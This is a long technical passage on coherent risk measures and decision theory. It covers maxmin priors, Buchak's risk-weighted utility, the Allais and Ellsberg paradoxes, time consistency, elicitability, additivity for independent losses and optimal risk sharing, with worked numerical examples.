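A risk measure also describes the preferences of an agent who always picks the loss with the smaller measured risk. The inequality ρ(X) ≥ E[X] then expresses risk aversion, and if ρ collapses to the mean, the agent is risk-neutral. Decision theorists reached many of the same functionals by asking what preferences a rational agent can have, and they disagree about whether this kind of risk aversion is rational.

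### Curved utility or weighted probabilities

Under expected utility theory, the agent assigns a utility u(x) to each amount of money x and ranks losses by E[u(−X)]. If u is linear, the agent ranks losses by expected value. If u is concave, each further loss of 1 lowers utility by more than the one before, and the agent would accept a certain loss above E[X] to avoid X. The risk aversion comes entirely from the utilities, because the agent still weights each outcome by its probability. The entropic measure ranks losses this way, with u(x) = −exp(−γx).

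Expected utility under P yields a coherent measure only if utility is linear. Let v(x) = −u(−x) be the disutility of losing x, and let c be the certain equivalent of an even chance of losing 0 or 1, meaning the certain loss that is exactly as bad. By translation invariance and positive homogeneity, a + ch is the certain equivalent of an even chance of losing a or a + h, so

v(a + ch) = ½v(a) + ½v(a + h) for all a and all h > 0.

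If v has a positive slope at some point a, letting h shrink to zero at a gives c = ½. The value of v at the midpoint of any interval is then the average of its values at the endpoints, and an increasing function with this property is a straight line. A risk-averse agent with a coherent, law-invariant measure must therefore weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities.

### The worst of several priors

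In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for an agent who ranks options by their smallest expected utility over a set of probability measures, called priors. Two of the axioms are especially important. Under certainty independence, mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

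In their proof, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive a functional I of utilities that is monotone, superadditive and positively homogeneous, and that rises by c when every utility rises by c. With linear utility, ρ(X) = −I(−X) has the four coherence properties. Translation invariance and positive homogeneity come from certainty independence, and subadditivity comes from uncertainty aversion. The smallest value of E_Q[−X] over the priors is minus the largest value of E_Q[X], so the set of priors is the dual set of ρ. An agent who rejects positive homogeneity can have variational preferences. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje, 2023) describes these as adding a separate plausibility index to each prior. With linear utility, variational preferences correspond to convex risk measures.

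A paradox that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 motivated the use of several priors. Suppose someone will lose 100 if a ball drawn from an urn has a certain colour. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the known urn, whichever colour triggers the loss. No single probability explains this, since red and black in the unknown urn cannot both have a probability above one half. If the priors give red in the unknown urn any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the measured risk for either colour is 60 in that urn and 50 in the known one.

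The theory of imprecise probability describes the same sets of measures through prices. The lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price at which an agent will buy it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. For a contract that pays X, these are −ρ(−X) and ρ(X), the insurer's two prices from the earlier sections. A contract that pays 100 if the unknown urn yields red has a lower prevision of 40 and an upper prevision of 60, and at prices in between the agent need not trade.

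A maxmin agent, by contrast, can rank any two options. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* derives both attitudes from one set of priors. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the priors is at least as high as the other's. With linear utility, X is at least as good as Y under every prior exactly when ρ(X − Y) ≤ 0. If ρ is law-invariant, P is one of the priors, so choosing the loss with the larger mean under P is never objectively rational.

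### Yaari's dual theory and Buchak's risk function

Maxmin agents need no reference probability. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, kept a single probability and changed the independence requirement. In expected utility theory, an agent who prefers one loss to another must keep that preference when each occurs only with some probability and is otherwise replaced by a third loss. Yaari required the agent to keep the preference when payments are mixed, such as by holding half of each loss. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) formulates this mixing as averaging quantile functions, which amounts to combining comonotone losses.

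As Laeven and Stadje retell it, Yaari made the change because a utility function determines both how an agent values wealth and how the agent treats risk, which he called "horses of different colors". In the dual theory, utility is linear in money and a function ψ transforms the probability of wealth exceeding each level. Yaari gave a profit-maximizing firm as a case where linearity is natural. The negative of Yaari's functional is the distortion risk measure with g(t) = 1 − ψ(1 − t). If ψ is convex, then g is concave, so the risk measure is coherent.

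The philosopher Lara Buchak built on this approach in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Briggs (2015), in a review also titled *Risk and Rationality*, stresses that Buchak offers a rival account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains how the agent values a gamble. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r rises from 0 to 1. With linear utility, r has the same role as Yaari's ψ.

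Take r(p) = p² and the loss L. The worst outcome is −200. The agent does at least as well as −50 with probability 0.95 and gets 0 with probability 0.80, so the risk-weighted expected utility is

−200 + 0.95² · 150 + 0.80² · 50 = −32.625.

In the notation of risk measures, g(t) = 1 − (1 − t)² = 2t − t², so g(0.20) = 0.36 and g(0.05) = 0.0975, and

ρ(L) = 50 · 0.36 + 150 · 0.0975 = 32.625.

The number also equals the expected value of the larger of two independent copies of L. It is nearly twice the mean, and the ratio is the same for one hundredth of L. An expected utility agent with a smooth utility function would be almost risk-neutral about such a small share.

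Buchak calls an agent risk-avoidant if their r is strictly convex. Mogensen distinguishes this from risk aversion, which means always disliking a mean-preserving spread of some good. Under expected utility, risk aversion requires diminishing marginal utility, but a risk-avoidant agent can be risk-averse while valuing every unit equally.

### Ambiguity aversion with a single probability

Decision theorists call an agent probabilistically sophisticated if there is a probability P such that the agent is indifferent between any two options that have the same distribution under P. This is law invariance, except that a risk manager takes P as given while a decision theorist infers it from the agent's choices. Ellsberg's choices violate probabilistic sophistication because no single probability explains them.

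A coherent, law-invariant measure belongs to an agent who has several priors and is also probabilistically sophisticated. Marinacci (2002), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors*, showed how narrow that combination is. Grant and Kajii (2005), in *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors*, state the theorem for a maxmin agent whose priors form a convex, compact set of atomless probability measures. Suppose there is an event A with

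0 < min Q(A) = max Q(A) < 1, with Q running over the priors.

Suppose all of the agent's priors assign some event the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1. Then the agent is probabilistically sophisticated if and only if the agent maximises expected utility under a single probability. One such event is therefore enough to remove all ambiguity for a probabilistically sophisticated agent.

Grant and Kajii derive this from a description of all probabilistically sophisticated maxmin agents, which does not require such an event. Each agent ranks options by the minimum of several rank-dependent expectations. With linear utility and the sign reversed, this minimum becomes the largest of several distortion risk measures with concave g, as in Kusuoka's formula. If all priors assign A the same probability t = P(A), then every g in the formula must satisfy g(t) + g(1 − t) = 1. A concave g that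 runs from 0 to 1 is never below the diagonal, so this requires g(t) = t. A concave function that touches the diagonal between its endpoints coincides with it, so every g is the identity.

An agent who is averse to ambiguity but ranks options by one probability therefore cannot have precise beliefs about anything uncertain, including a fair coin. The priors give heads every probability from 0.25 to 0.75 under the risk function p², and every probability from 0 to 1 under ES_0.9. Such sets make more sense as a description of how much the agent dislikes risk than as a lack of information about the coin.

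Strzalecki (2011), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences*, showed that Marinacci's condition holds exactly when the independence axiom holds for bets on some event. The axiom fails for bets on the coin under p². Losing 100 on heads is as bad as losing 75 for certain, but this indifference disappears when each is averaged with a loss of 100 on tails. The first average is a certain loss of 50, while the second is a certain loss of 37.5 plus another 50 on tails, which has a measured risk of 75. They differ because the loss on tails hedges the loss on heads but not the certain loss. Strzalecki also extended the theorem to variational preferences, under a continuity assumption and with unbounded utility.

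Marinacci considered the condition mild because it requires only one unambiguous event. Grant and Kajii reply that this argument is persuasive only if the set of priors represents perceived ambiguity and nothing else. The condition excludes a family of preferences that economists use, in which the agent mixes a central prior with extreme ones. Written as risk measures, the family Grant and Kajii study is ε · ES_1(X) + (1 − ε) · ES_γ(X), a mixture of the worst case and an expected shortfall.

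Laeven and Stadje model an agent who is averse to both risk and ambiguity but treats them differently. The agent transforms known probabilities within each state of the world, then takes the worst average over priors on the states. Let each state be a composition of Ellsberg's unknown urn, with between 40 and 60 percent red balls, and let r(p) = p². A loss of 100 on red has measured risk 75 in the known urn and 100 · g(0.60) = 84 in the unknown one. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the unknown urn, as well as a risk premium in the known one. However, law invariance holds only where the probabilities are known, much as it does for a manager who trusts P on only some events.

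### Insurance and dependence

Risk aversion usually means preferring a certain amount to an uncertain one with the same mean, but a critic can ask why the benchmark should be the mean and not, say, the median. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2025) defines risk aversion through insurance instead. In one example, excess rain and drought are equally likely. Excess rain ruins a wine grower, and drought ruins a rice farmer. A contract that pays 1 if there is excess rain has the same distribution as one that pays 1 if there is drought, but each fully insures only one of the two farmers.

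Suppose too much rain and drought each have probability 0.1, and the wine grower, who loses 1 if it rains too much, uses r(p) = p². Without insurance, the measured risk is g(0.1) = 0.19. The rain contract removes the loss, so it is worth 0.19 to the grower. The drought contract leaves the loss in place and adds a gain of 1 in a drought. This lowers the measured risk only to 0.18, so the contract is worth 0.01.

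An agent is propense to full insurance if, at any given price, they find full insurance at least as good as any other contract with the same distribution. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that for transitive, law-invariant preferences this is equivalent to ordinary risk aversion. Their proof uses the lemma that every loss with mean zero has the same distribution as W − W′ for some identically distributed W and W′. For example, if the loss is −1, −1 or 2 with equal probability, W can be the running totals −1, −2 and 0, and W′ the previous totals 0, −1 and −2.

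Let X be any loss with mean μ, and choose W and W′ so that X − μ is distributed as W − W′. Someone who faces the loss W can pay μ for a contract that pays W, which leaves a sure loss of μ. If the contract pays W′ instead, the remaining loss is W − W′ + μ, which is distributed as X. Preferring the first contract, which fully insures W, therefore means preferring a sure loss of μ to X.

The lemma also gives a short proof of the lower bound for coherent measures. Subadditivity implies ρ(W) ≤ ρ(W − W′) + ρ(W′), and ρ(W) = ρ(W′) by law invariance, so ρ(W − W′) ≥ 0. Translation invariance then gives ρ(X) ≥ μ. The proof does not use positive homogeneity.

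Aversion to every increase in spread is a stronger requirement than ordinary risk aversion. For continuous preferences, Maccheroni and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a propensity to proportional insurance, and also to a propensity to insurance with a deductible and a limit. In Yaari's theory, ordinary risk aversion requires only g(t) ≥ t, while the stronger kind requires a concave g. Suppose g(t) equals t up to 0.1, rises in a straight line to 1 at t = 0.2 and stays there. The measured risk of a loss is then never below its mean. But replacing the two positive amounts of L with their average of 87.5 makes the loss less spread out and raises its measured risk from 50 + 150 · 0.05 = 57.5 to 87.5.

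An agent is dependence neutral if, whatever other loss they already face, they consider any two contracts with the same distribution equally good. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that, for transitive, law-invariant preferences, dependence neutrality is equivalent to risk neutrality and to indifference between full insurance and any contract with the same distribution and price. If the agent also strictly prefers more money for certain, the ranking is by expected value. The argument above, with indifference in place of preference, proves the first equivalence.

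The result needs neither convexity nor continuity, but it assumes neutrality for every loss, whereas the collapse theorems assume it for only one. Liebrich notes that the two kinds of condition are equivalent in the setting of those theorems. An agent who values each contract by its distribution alone, regardless of the rest of the portfolio, must therefore use the expected value, so law invariance has to apply to the agent's whole position.

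### Whether a rational agent may violate independence

The best-known choices that violate expected utility theory are those Maurice Allais described in 1953. A lottery has 100 tickets and pays the following amounts in millions of dollars. The last two columns give the certain gain that an agent would value as much as each gamble, first for an agent who puts weight 0.7 on the expected value and 0.3 on the worst case, and then for one with r(p) = p² and linear utility.

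| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | 0.7 mean, 0.3 worst case | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.973 | 1.020 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.012 |

People typically prefer B to A but C to D, as Mogensen reports. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. Anyone who ignores the tickets on which two options agree must therefore prefer both B and D, or both A and C. Leonard Savage called the rule of ignoring such tickets the sure-thing principle, and the independence axiom imposes the same requirement on mixtures of probabilities. The coherent measure in the fifth column produces the typical choices with linear utility. The risk function p² does not, because it ranks A slightly above B.

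Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, defends such preferences as intuitively appealing and apparently consistent. Expected utility theory does not let an agent care about global properties of a gamble, such as its minimum. On Buchak's view, the 89 shared tickets matter because they help to make a million certain only in the first pair. The dispute is mainly over whether that is a good reason to treat the two pairs differently. A defender of independence will say that only one ticket can be drawn, so what the others would have paid is irrelevant once the draw is made. Buchak's agent, however, chooses before the draw, when any ticket could still be drawn.

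Another reply accepts the choices but denies that they conflict with expected utility theory. Mogensen traces it to Howard Raiffa, who suggested in 1968 that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a worse outcome than simply getting nothing, because it brings regret. This redescription fits people who would feel that regret, but not someone who would feel none and still wants the guarantee. And if outcomes may include every feature of the gamble, expected utility theory rules out very little.

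Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only expected utility maximisers are rational. Pettigrew adds that expected utility theory can capture the preferences of Buchak's agents after all, and Briggs adds that these agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Replying to both, Buchak rejects their arguments but grants that they show some drawbacks of her theory.

L illustrates the loss of simplicity. If a loss occurs, it is 50 with probability 0.75 and 200 with probability 0.25, and under p² the certain equivalent of that gamble is 200 − 0.75² · 150 = 115.625. An expected utility maximiser could replace the gamble with its certain equivalent and still evaluate L correctly. Under p², a loss of 115.625 with probability 0.20 has a measured risk of 41.625, while L has 32.625, so Buchak's agent has to assess the whole gamble at once. Plans that unfold over time raise a further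 problem of consistency.

A different worry is that such an agent will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) discusses this objection in an exchange with James Joyce, and the Allais choices in one with Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg. Consider an agent with r(p) = p² who owns two claims, one that pays 100 on heads and one that pays 100 on tails. Each alone is worth 25 to the agent, so a buyer might try to get a certain 100 for 60 by offering 30 for each. But an agent who values the whole position refuses the first sale, because the two claims together guarantee 100, while 30 in cash and the remaining claim are together worth only 55. Only an agent who values each claim separately would make both sales, and no risk-averse, law-invariant agent should value them that way.

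Allais and Savage argued about independence at a colloquium in Paris in 1952. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests moving the debate to transitivity and the reduction principle. Under the reduction principle, preferences depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, which is law invariance. Allais's choices violate independence but respect the reduction principle, so an agent with a law-invariant coherent risk measure can make them. Ellsberg's choices violate the reduction principle, so an agent who makes them has to give up law invariance for at least some events.

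## Further requirements that leave only a few functionals

Kusuoka's formula gives a coherent, law-invariant risk measure for every set of weightings, and a supervisor cannot use the axioms to choose among them. Three further requirements narrow the choice drastically: that measurements made at different dates agree, that forecasts of measured risk can be ranked by comparing them with outcomes, and that the measured risks of independent losses add up.

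### Evaluating a loss in two stages

Suppose a firm measures a loss today and again tomorrow, after it has received some news. Let ρ₀(X) be today's measured risk and ρ₁(X) tomorrow's, which depends on the news. Time consistency requires

ρ₀(X) = ρ₀(ρ₁(X)).

Today's capital requirement must therefore stay the same if we replace the loss with the capital it will require tomorrow. The expected value meets this condition because the average of conditional averages is the overall average, and the worst case does because the largest of several maxima is the overall maximum.

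Expected shortfall does not meet this requirement. The table gives ES_0.9 for the running example L and a second loss M. The news is either A or B, each with probability one half.

| Loss | After news A | After news B | ES_0.9 after A | ES_0.9 after B | Two-stage value | ES_0.9 today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 200 with probability 0.05, otherwise 0 | 100 for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 125 |
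| L | 200 with probability 0.10, otherwise 0 | 50 with probability 0.30, otherwise 0 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 125 |

Today, the worst tenth of outcomes for M consists of every outcome of 200 and enough outcomes of 100 from news B to fill the rest, so its average is (0.025 · 200 + 0.075 · 100)/0.10 = 125. After news A, the worst tenth includes some zeros, so its average is only 100. A trader can exploit this difference, because the firm would pay 120 today to get rid of M and would take it back tomorrow for 105, whatever the news. The firm would then hold M again and be 15 poorer.

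*A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) also covers two weaker conditions, due to Stefan Weber. Under rejection consistency, a loss is unacceptable today if it will be unacceptable tomorrow whatever the news. Expected shortfall satisfies this, because the worst tenths after A and after B together form a tenth of all outcomes, and no tenth has a higher average loss than the worst one. Under acceptance consistency, a loss is acceptable today if it will certainly be acceptable tomorrow. Expected shortfall violates this, since M − 100 needs no capital tomorrow but 25 today.

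Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that full time consistency leaves only the entropic family. They assume that ρ₀ is law-invariant and relevant, meaning that it gives positive risk to any loss that is never negative and is positive with some probability. Law-invariant coherent measures are always relevant, by the lower bound. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that two periods are enough, provided that each period brings fresh randomness. If the measures are monotone and translation-invariant and assign zero to the zero loss, then at every date t

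ρ_t(X) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γX) | information at t]

for some γ, where γ = 0 stands for the conditional expected value and γ = ∞ for the conditional worst case. The theorem assumes neither convexity nor continuity. The measure is convex exactly when γ is not negative.

The proof by Beiglböck and colleagues first shows that if a loss Y is independent of tomorrow's news, its measured risk tomorrow, ρ₁(Y), must be the same whatever the news. Otherwise there would be two equally likely events, one on which ρ₁(Y) is at least b and one on which it is at most a, with a < b. A loss that equals Y − a on the first event and zero elsewhere has the same distribution as one that equals Y − a on the second event and zero elsewhere. But time consistency makes today's measured risk positive for the first loss and zero or less for the second, which contradicts law invariance.

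If tomorrow's news selects one of several distributions and an independent draw from it then determines the loss, time consistency lets us replace each distribution with its certain equivalent without changing ρ₀. Buchak's agents lose this simplification. A theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti implies that, apart from the worst-case loss, only certain equivalents of the form v⁻¹(E[v(X)]) permit such replacements, so the agent maximises expected utility. Translation invariance then requires v(x + m) = a(m)v(x) + b(m), which makes v linear or exponential.

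Doubling a loss under the entropic measure gives twice the value that the original loss would have with γ doubled. Positive homogeneity therefore leaves only γ = 0 and γ = ∞, so the expected value and the worst case are the only coherent entropic measures. A similar restriction applies to measures of spread. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Recursive Dynamic Deviation Measures and Risk Sharing* requires today's deviation to equal the expected deviation after tomorrow plus the deviation of tomorrow's conditional mean, and shows that only multiples of the variance are law-invariant.

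One way to keep expected shortfall is to weaken law invariance. The theorem assumes that ρ₀ assigns the same risk to two bets with the same distribution today, even if one depends on a coin toss tomorrow and the other on a toss the day after. Beiglböck and colleagues require this only if the information about both losses also arrives in the same way, a condition they call adapted law invariance. Relevant, time-consistent measures with the Fatou property satisfy this condition exactly when one can build them backwards in time, applying an ordinary law-invariant measure in each period. In the coherent case, each period has its own Kusuoka formula.

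A supervisor can then apply ES_0.9 period by period, which gives the two-stage values in the table. Each step gives at least the conditional expected loss, so the result is never below E[X]. The collapse to the mean now applies only within a period. If the first period uses the expected value and the second uses ES_0.9, bets that end tomorrow have no bid–ask spread, but bets that end the day after do. An extra period makes the rule milder for M, but more periods can make it much harsher. Suppose a loss of 1 occurs only if three independent events happen, one on each of three successive days, each with probability 0.1. Applying ES_0.9 once gives 0.01, but applying it daily gives 1, the worst case.

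### Ranking forecasts of measured risk

A supervisor can compare risk forecasts from two models using a scoring function s(x, y), which assigns a penalty to the forecast x when the loss turns out to be y. A risk measure is elicitable if, for some scoring function, the true measured risk is the only forecast with the smallest expected penalty. Squared error does this for the expected value. For value at risk at level p, the penalty can be p times the error when the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 − p times the error when it falls short, as long as the quantile is unique. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, recalls simulations by Tilmann Gneiting in which an unsuitable score ranked skilful forecasts below a forecast of no change.

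Kent Osband found a necessary condition in 1985. If two distributions have the same measured risk t, any mixture of them must also have measured risk t, because t minimises the expected penalty under both distributions and the expected penalty under the mixture is an average of the two. Expected shortfall fails this test. The two conditional distributions of the loss M both have an ES_0.9 of 100, but their mixture has an ES_0.9 of 125.

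Ziegel proved that the expected value is the only elicitable measure among those with a single weighting, which the literature calls spectral risk measures. A short calculation with the distortion function g shows why. Let a loss be h with probability t and −l otherwise, with h and l chosen so that its measured risk is zero. Mixing it with the zero loss, in proportions λ and 1 − λ, must again give zero, so

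(1 − g(t)) · g(λt) = g(t) · (1 − g(1 − λ + λt)).

Letting λ go to 0 gives g(t) = t/(t + C(1 − t)) for t > 0, where C is the slope of g at 1 divided by its slope at 0. Substituting this into the equation for other values of λ leaves only C = 1, which gives the expected value, and C = 0, which gives the worst case.

The worst case passes Osband's test but is still not elicitable. Suppose a loss is b with a small probability ε and a smaller amount a otherwise. The forecast b would have to score better than the forecast a for every ε > 0. In the limit as ε goes to 0, b would score at least as well as a when the loss is certain to be a, but a should then be the only best forecast.

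Measures with several weightings have one more possibility. The expectile at level τ is the number x that solves

τ · E[max(X − x, 0)] = (1 − τ) · E[max(x − X, 0)].

The expectile at level τ is the forecast that minimises expected squared error, with weight τ on errors where the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 − τ where it falls short. The expectile at level 1/2 is the expected value, and expectiles at higher levels are also coherent. Ziegel showed that these are the only elicitable law-invariant coherent measures. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) also credits the result to Steinwart and colleagues and to Bellini and Bignozzi. The argument starts with a loss that is 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise. Its risk must equal t/(t + C(1 − t)) for some C above 0 and at most 1, which is its expectile at level τ = 1/(1 + C).

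For L, the expectile at level 0.8 is 43.75. Capital of this amount leaves an expected unpaid loss of 8.75 and expected unused capital of 35, four times as much. In Kusuoka's formula, the maximizing weighting for L puts 0.625 on the expected value and 0.375 on ES_0.8, which gives 0.625 · 17.5 + 0.375 · 87.5 = 43.75. The weighting changes with the loss, so expectiles are not additive for comonotone losses, as *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out. The lower and upper layers of L have expectiles of 25 and about 26.1, which sum to more than 43.75.

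Supporters of expected shortfall have a good reply. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that value at risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair if the losses have finite means and unique p-quantiles. For losses with positive expected shortfall, one suitable score for the forecasts v and e is

s(v, e, y) = (v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − p))/e + log e.

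By the minimum formula for expected shortfall, the true value at risk minimises the expected value of the first bracket, and the minimum is ES_p. The remaining expression, ES_p/e + log e, is smallest at e = ES_p. Value at risk at level 0.9 is 0 after news A and 100 after news B, so the two distributions have different pairs of value at risk and expected shortfall, and the loss M is no longer an obstacle.

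This method ranks pairs of forecasts, so a good forecast of expected shortfall can rank below a worse one if it is paired with a bad forecast of value at risk. For L at level 0.9, the correct pair (50, 125) has an expected score of about 5.83, where lower is better. The pair (0, 125) has the correct expected shortfall but scores 6.23. It ranks behind (50, 100), which scores 5.86 with an expected shortfall that is 20 percent too low.

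Fissler and Ziegel extend the result to weightings on finitely many levels below the worst case. Each additional level requires another forecast. The earlier measure, with weights on ES_0, ES_0.8 and ES_0.95, is elicitable together with three other numbers.

### Adding up independent losses

If an insurer covers unrelated risks in separate branches, it may want ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) whenever X and Y are independent. Expected shortfall violates this condition. In the earlier example of two independent losses, ES_0.95 was 80 for each loss and 103.2 for the sum. The entropic measure satisfies it, because the expected value of exp(γX) · exp(γY) is the product of the expected values of the two factors.

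Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, found every functional of this kind. Let K_γ be the entropic measure with parameter γ, where K_0 is the expected value and K_∞ and K_−∞ are the largest and smallest possible loss. A monotone, law-invariant functional of bounded losses on an atomless space that leaves constants unchanged is additive for independent losses if and only if

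ρ(X) = ∫ K_γ(X) μ(dγ)

for some probability measure μ on the values of γ from −∞ to ∞. The measure μ is unique. It puts all its weight on γ ≥ 0 exactly when ρ(X) is never below E[X].

The main step in the proof is to add the same independent noise to both variables. Suppose K_γ(X) > K_γ(Y) for every γ, including γ = ±∞. Mu and colleagues construct an independent, bounded Z, a normal variable with large variance and truncated tails, such that X + Z is at least as likely as Y + Z to exceed any given level. Monotonicity gives ρ(X + Z) ≥ ρ(Y + Z), and by additivity ρ(Z) cancels, leaving ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). So ρ depends only on the values K_γ(X) and respects their order, and a standard representation theorem then shows that ρ is an average of these values.

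In their example, the loss X is 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0, and the loss Y is uniform between −0.6 and 0.4. Y exceeds 0 more often than X does, with probability 0.4, but only X can exceed 0.4, so neither loss is smaller at every level. If we add a fair coin toss for 0.2 to both, X becomes worse at every level.

The same example shows how a bank can end up worse off when two of its desks decide separately. A desk that uses VaR_0.65 prefers X, with a value of 0, to Y, with a value of 0.05. Another desk can take on the coin toss with or without a fee of 0.05 and chooses to take it without the fee. The bank ends up with X plus the toss, although Y plus the toss and the fee would have been better at every level. Mu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, separate choices about independent risks never lead to such a result if and only if both desks use the same monotone additive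 functional.

Positive homogeneity removes most of these functionals. Since K_γ(λX)/λ = K_λγ(X), shrinking the position moves every finite γ towards 0, where K_γ is the expected value. If ρ(λX)/λ does not depend on λ, then ρ must be a weighted average of the expected value, the largest loss and the smallest loss. The lower bound excludes any weight on the smallest loss. For example, a weight of 0.1 would value a gain of 1 with probability 0.01 at more than 0.1, so the measured risk would be below the expected loss of −0.01. The coherent survivors are therefore

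ρ(X) = (1 − w) · E[X] + w · ES_1(X), with w between 0 and 1.

All these mixtures are indeed additive for independent losses, because with independence both worst cases can occur together.

Allowing unbounded losses rules out the worst case as well. *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (2019) shows that only multiples of the expected value remain on the space of losses with a finite moment of order p ≥ 1. If additivity must hold without independence, only the expected value remains even for bounded losses. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) includes this result. For coherent measures, this is the same collapse to the mean as before, because additivity for X and −X removes the bid–ask spread.

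### The surviving classes compared

The table lists the law-invariant measures that satisfy each requirement on its own. A shortfall risk measure is the smallest m for which the expected value of ℓ(X − m) stays within a limit, where ℓ is an increasing function. Fissler and Ziegel report that elicitable convex risk measures must have this form.

| Requirement | Convex measures that survive | Coherent measures that survive | Coherent examples, with values for L |
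|---|---|---|---|
| Time consistency | Entropic measures, γ from 0 to ∞ | Expected value and worst case | 17.5 and 200 |
| Elicitability | Shortfall risk measures | Expectiles, τ from 1/2 to below 1 | 43.75 for τ = 0.8 |
| Additivity for independent losses | Averages of entropic measures with γ ≥ 0 | Mixtures of expected value and worst case | 108.75 for w = 0.5 |

Among coherent measures, only the expected value is elicitable and meets at least one of the other two requirements. Without positive homogeneity, entropic measures are also available, and every one with finite γ ≥ 0 satisfies all three requirements. A supervisor who wants all three should therefore give up positive homogeneity.

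Time consistency is the most plausible of these as a requirement of rationality, because a trader could take 15 from the firm that held M. A defender of expected shortfall can answer that a firm which foresees tomorrow's valuation will not pay today to shed a loss that it will later take back. The firm could also choose a plan today and keep to it. Besides time consistency, the theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer requires that today's measure not depend on when information arrives. A firm that has to hold capital while it waits may reasonably care about this timing.

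Elicitability is mainly a convenience for estimation. An agent who knows the distribution of a loss can compute its expected shortfall and act on it without ever scoring a forecast. Ziegel considers elicitability crucial when nobody can assess whole predicted distributions, but otherwise a supervisor can score those distributions directly. Osband's condition on mixtures is more plausible as a requirement of rationality, because it requires that a loss which will be valued at 100 whatever the news be valued at 100 now. Expectiles satisfy both of Weber's weaker consistency conditions, since a loss is judged acceptable by comparing two expected values. They still violate full time consistency. With the news from the earlier table, the two-stage value of L at level 0.8 is about 55.5 instead of 43.75.

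Additivity for independent losses is convenient for a bank because it allows the bank to delegate decisions without checking how they combine. The desks in the example would have avoided their mistake if somebody had compared the totals. A single agent who evaluates the whole position does not need this property, and may want a measure that gives credit for diversification across independent losses.

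## The sharing problem and why a solution exists

A manufacturer faces the loss L and measures risk by ES_0.9, which gives 125. An insurer has no loss of its own and measures risk by the equal mixture of expected value and worst case, which gives 108.75 for L. If the insurer takes over L, the sum of their measured risks falls from 125 to 108.75. It falls further, to 105, if they split L into the two layers used earlier, the first 50 of the loss and the next 150. The insurer takes the lower layer, with a measured risk of 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 50 = 30, and the manufacturer keeps the upper layer, with a measured risk of 75. No other division of L gives a lower sum.

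Kenneth Arrow and Karl Borch studied the general problem in the early 1960s. In it, n agents with risk measures ρ₁, …, ρₙ start with losses X₁, …, Xₙ, which add up to X. An allocation is a list of losses Y₁, …, Yₙ that add up to X in every state. It is Pareto optimal if no other allocation lowers one agent's measured risk without raising another's. It is individually rational if no agent's measured risk increases, meaning ρᵢ(Yᵢ) ≤ ρᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i.

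### Dividing the risk and transferring the cash

If one agent pays another a fixed amount c, the payer's loss rises by c and the recipient's falls by c. By translation invariance, their measured risks change by the same amounts, so side payments don't change the sum of all agents' measured risks. An allocation is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when it minimises ρ₁(Y₁) + … + ρₙ(Yₙ).

An allocation that minimizes the sum of measured risks is Pareto optimal, because lowering one agent's measured risk without raising another's would lower the sum. For the other direction, suppose that some allocation Z₁, …, Zₙ has a sum smaller than that of Y₁, …, Yₙ by d > 0. Agent i then receives Zᵢ plus the cash amount ρᵢ(Yᵢ) − ρᵢ(Zᵢ) − d/n. The cash amounts add up to d − d = 0, so this is again an allocation of X. Every agent's measured risk is d/n lower than under the Yᵢ, so the Yᵢ were not Pareto optimal.

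The argument works only if the measured risks are finite and agents can move cash without restriction. *Optimal allocations with distortion risk measures and mixed risk attitudes* (2025) therefore states the equivalence for bounded losses and separately treats the case where agents can receive only non-negative parts.

Minimising the sum determines who bears which risk but leaves the cash payment to bargaining. Passing the lower layer to the insurer reduces the manufacturer's measured risk by 50 and raises the insurer's by 30, so any price from 30 to 50 is individually rational. Jouini and colleagues call the difference, here 20, the rent of risk exchange. A manufacturer who could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would propose a price just above 30. In experiments on such offers, known as ultimatum games, proposers do best when they give up about 30 to 40 percent of the gain, which here means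 a price of 36 to 38. Jouini and colleagues doubt that this result carries over to financial contracts, where they expect more rational behaviour.

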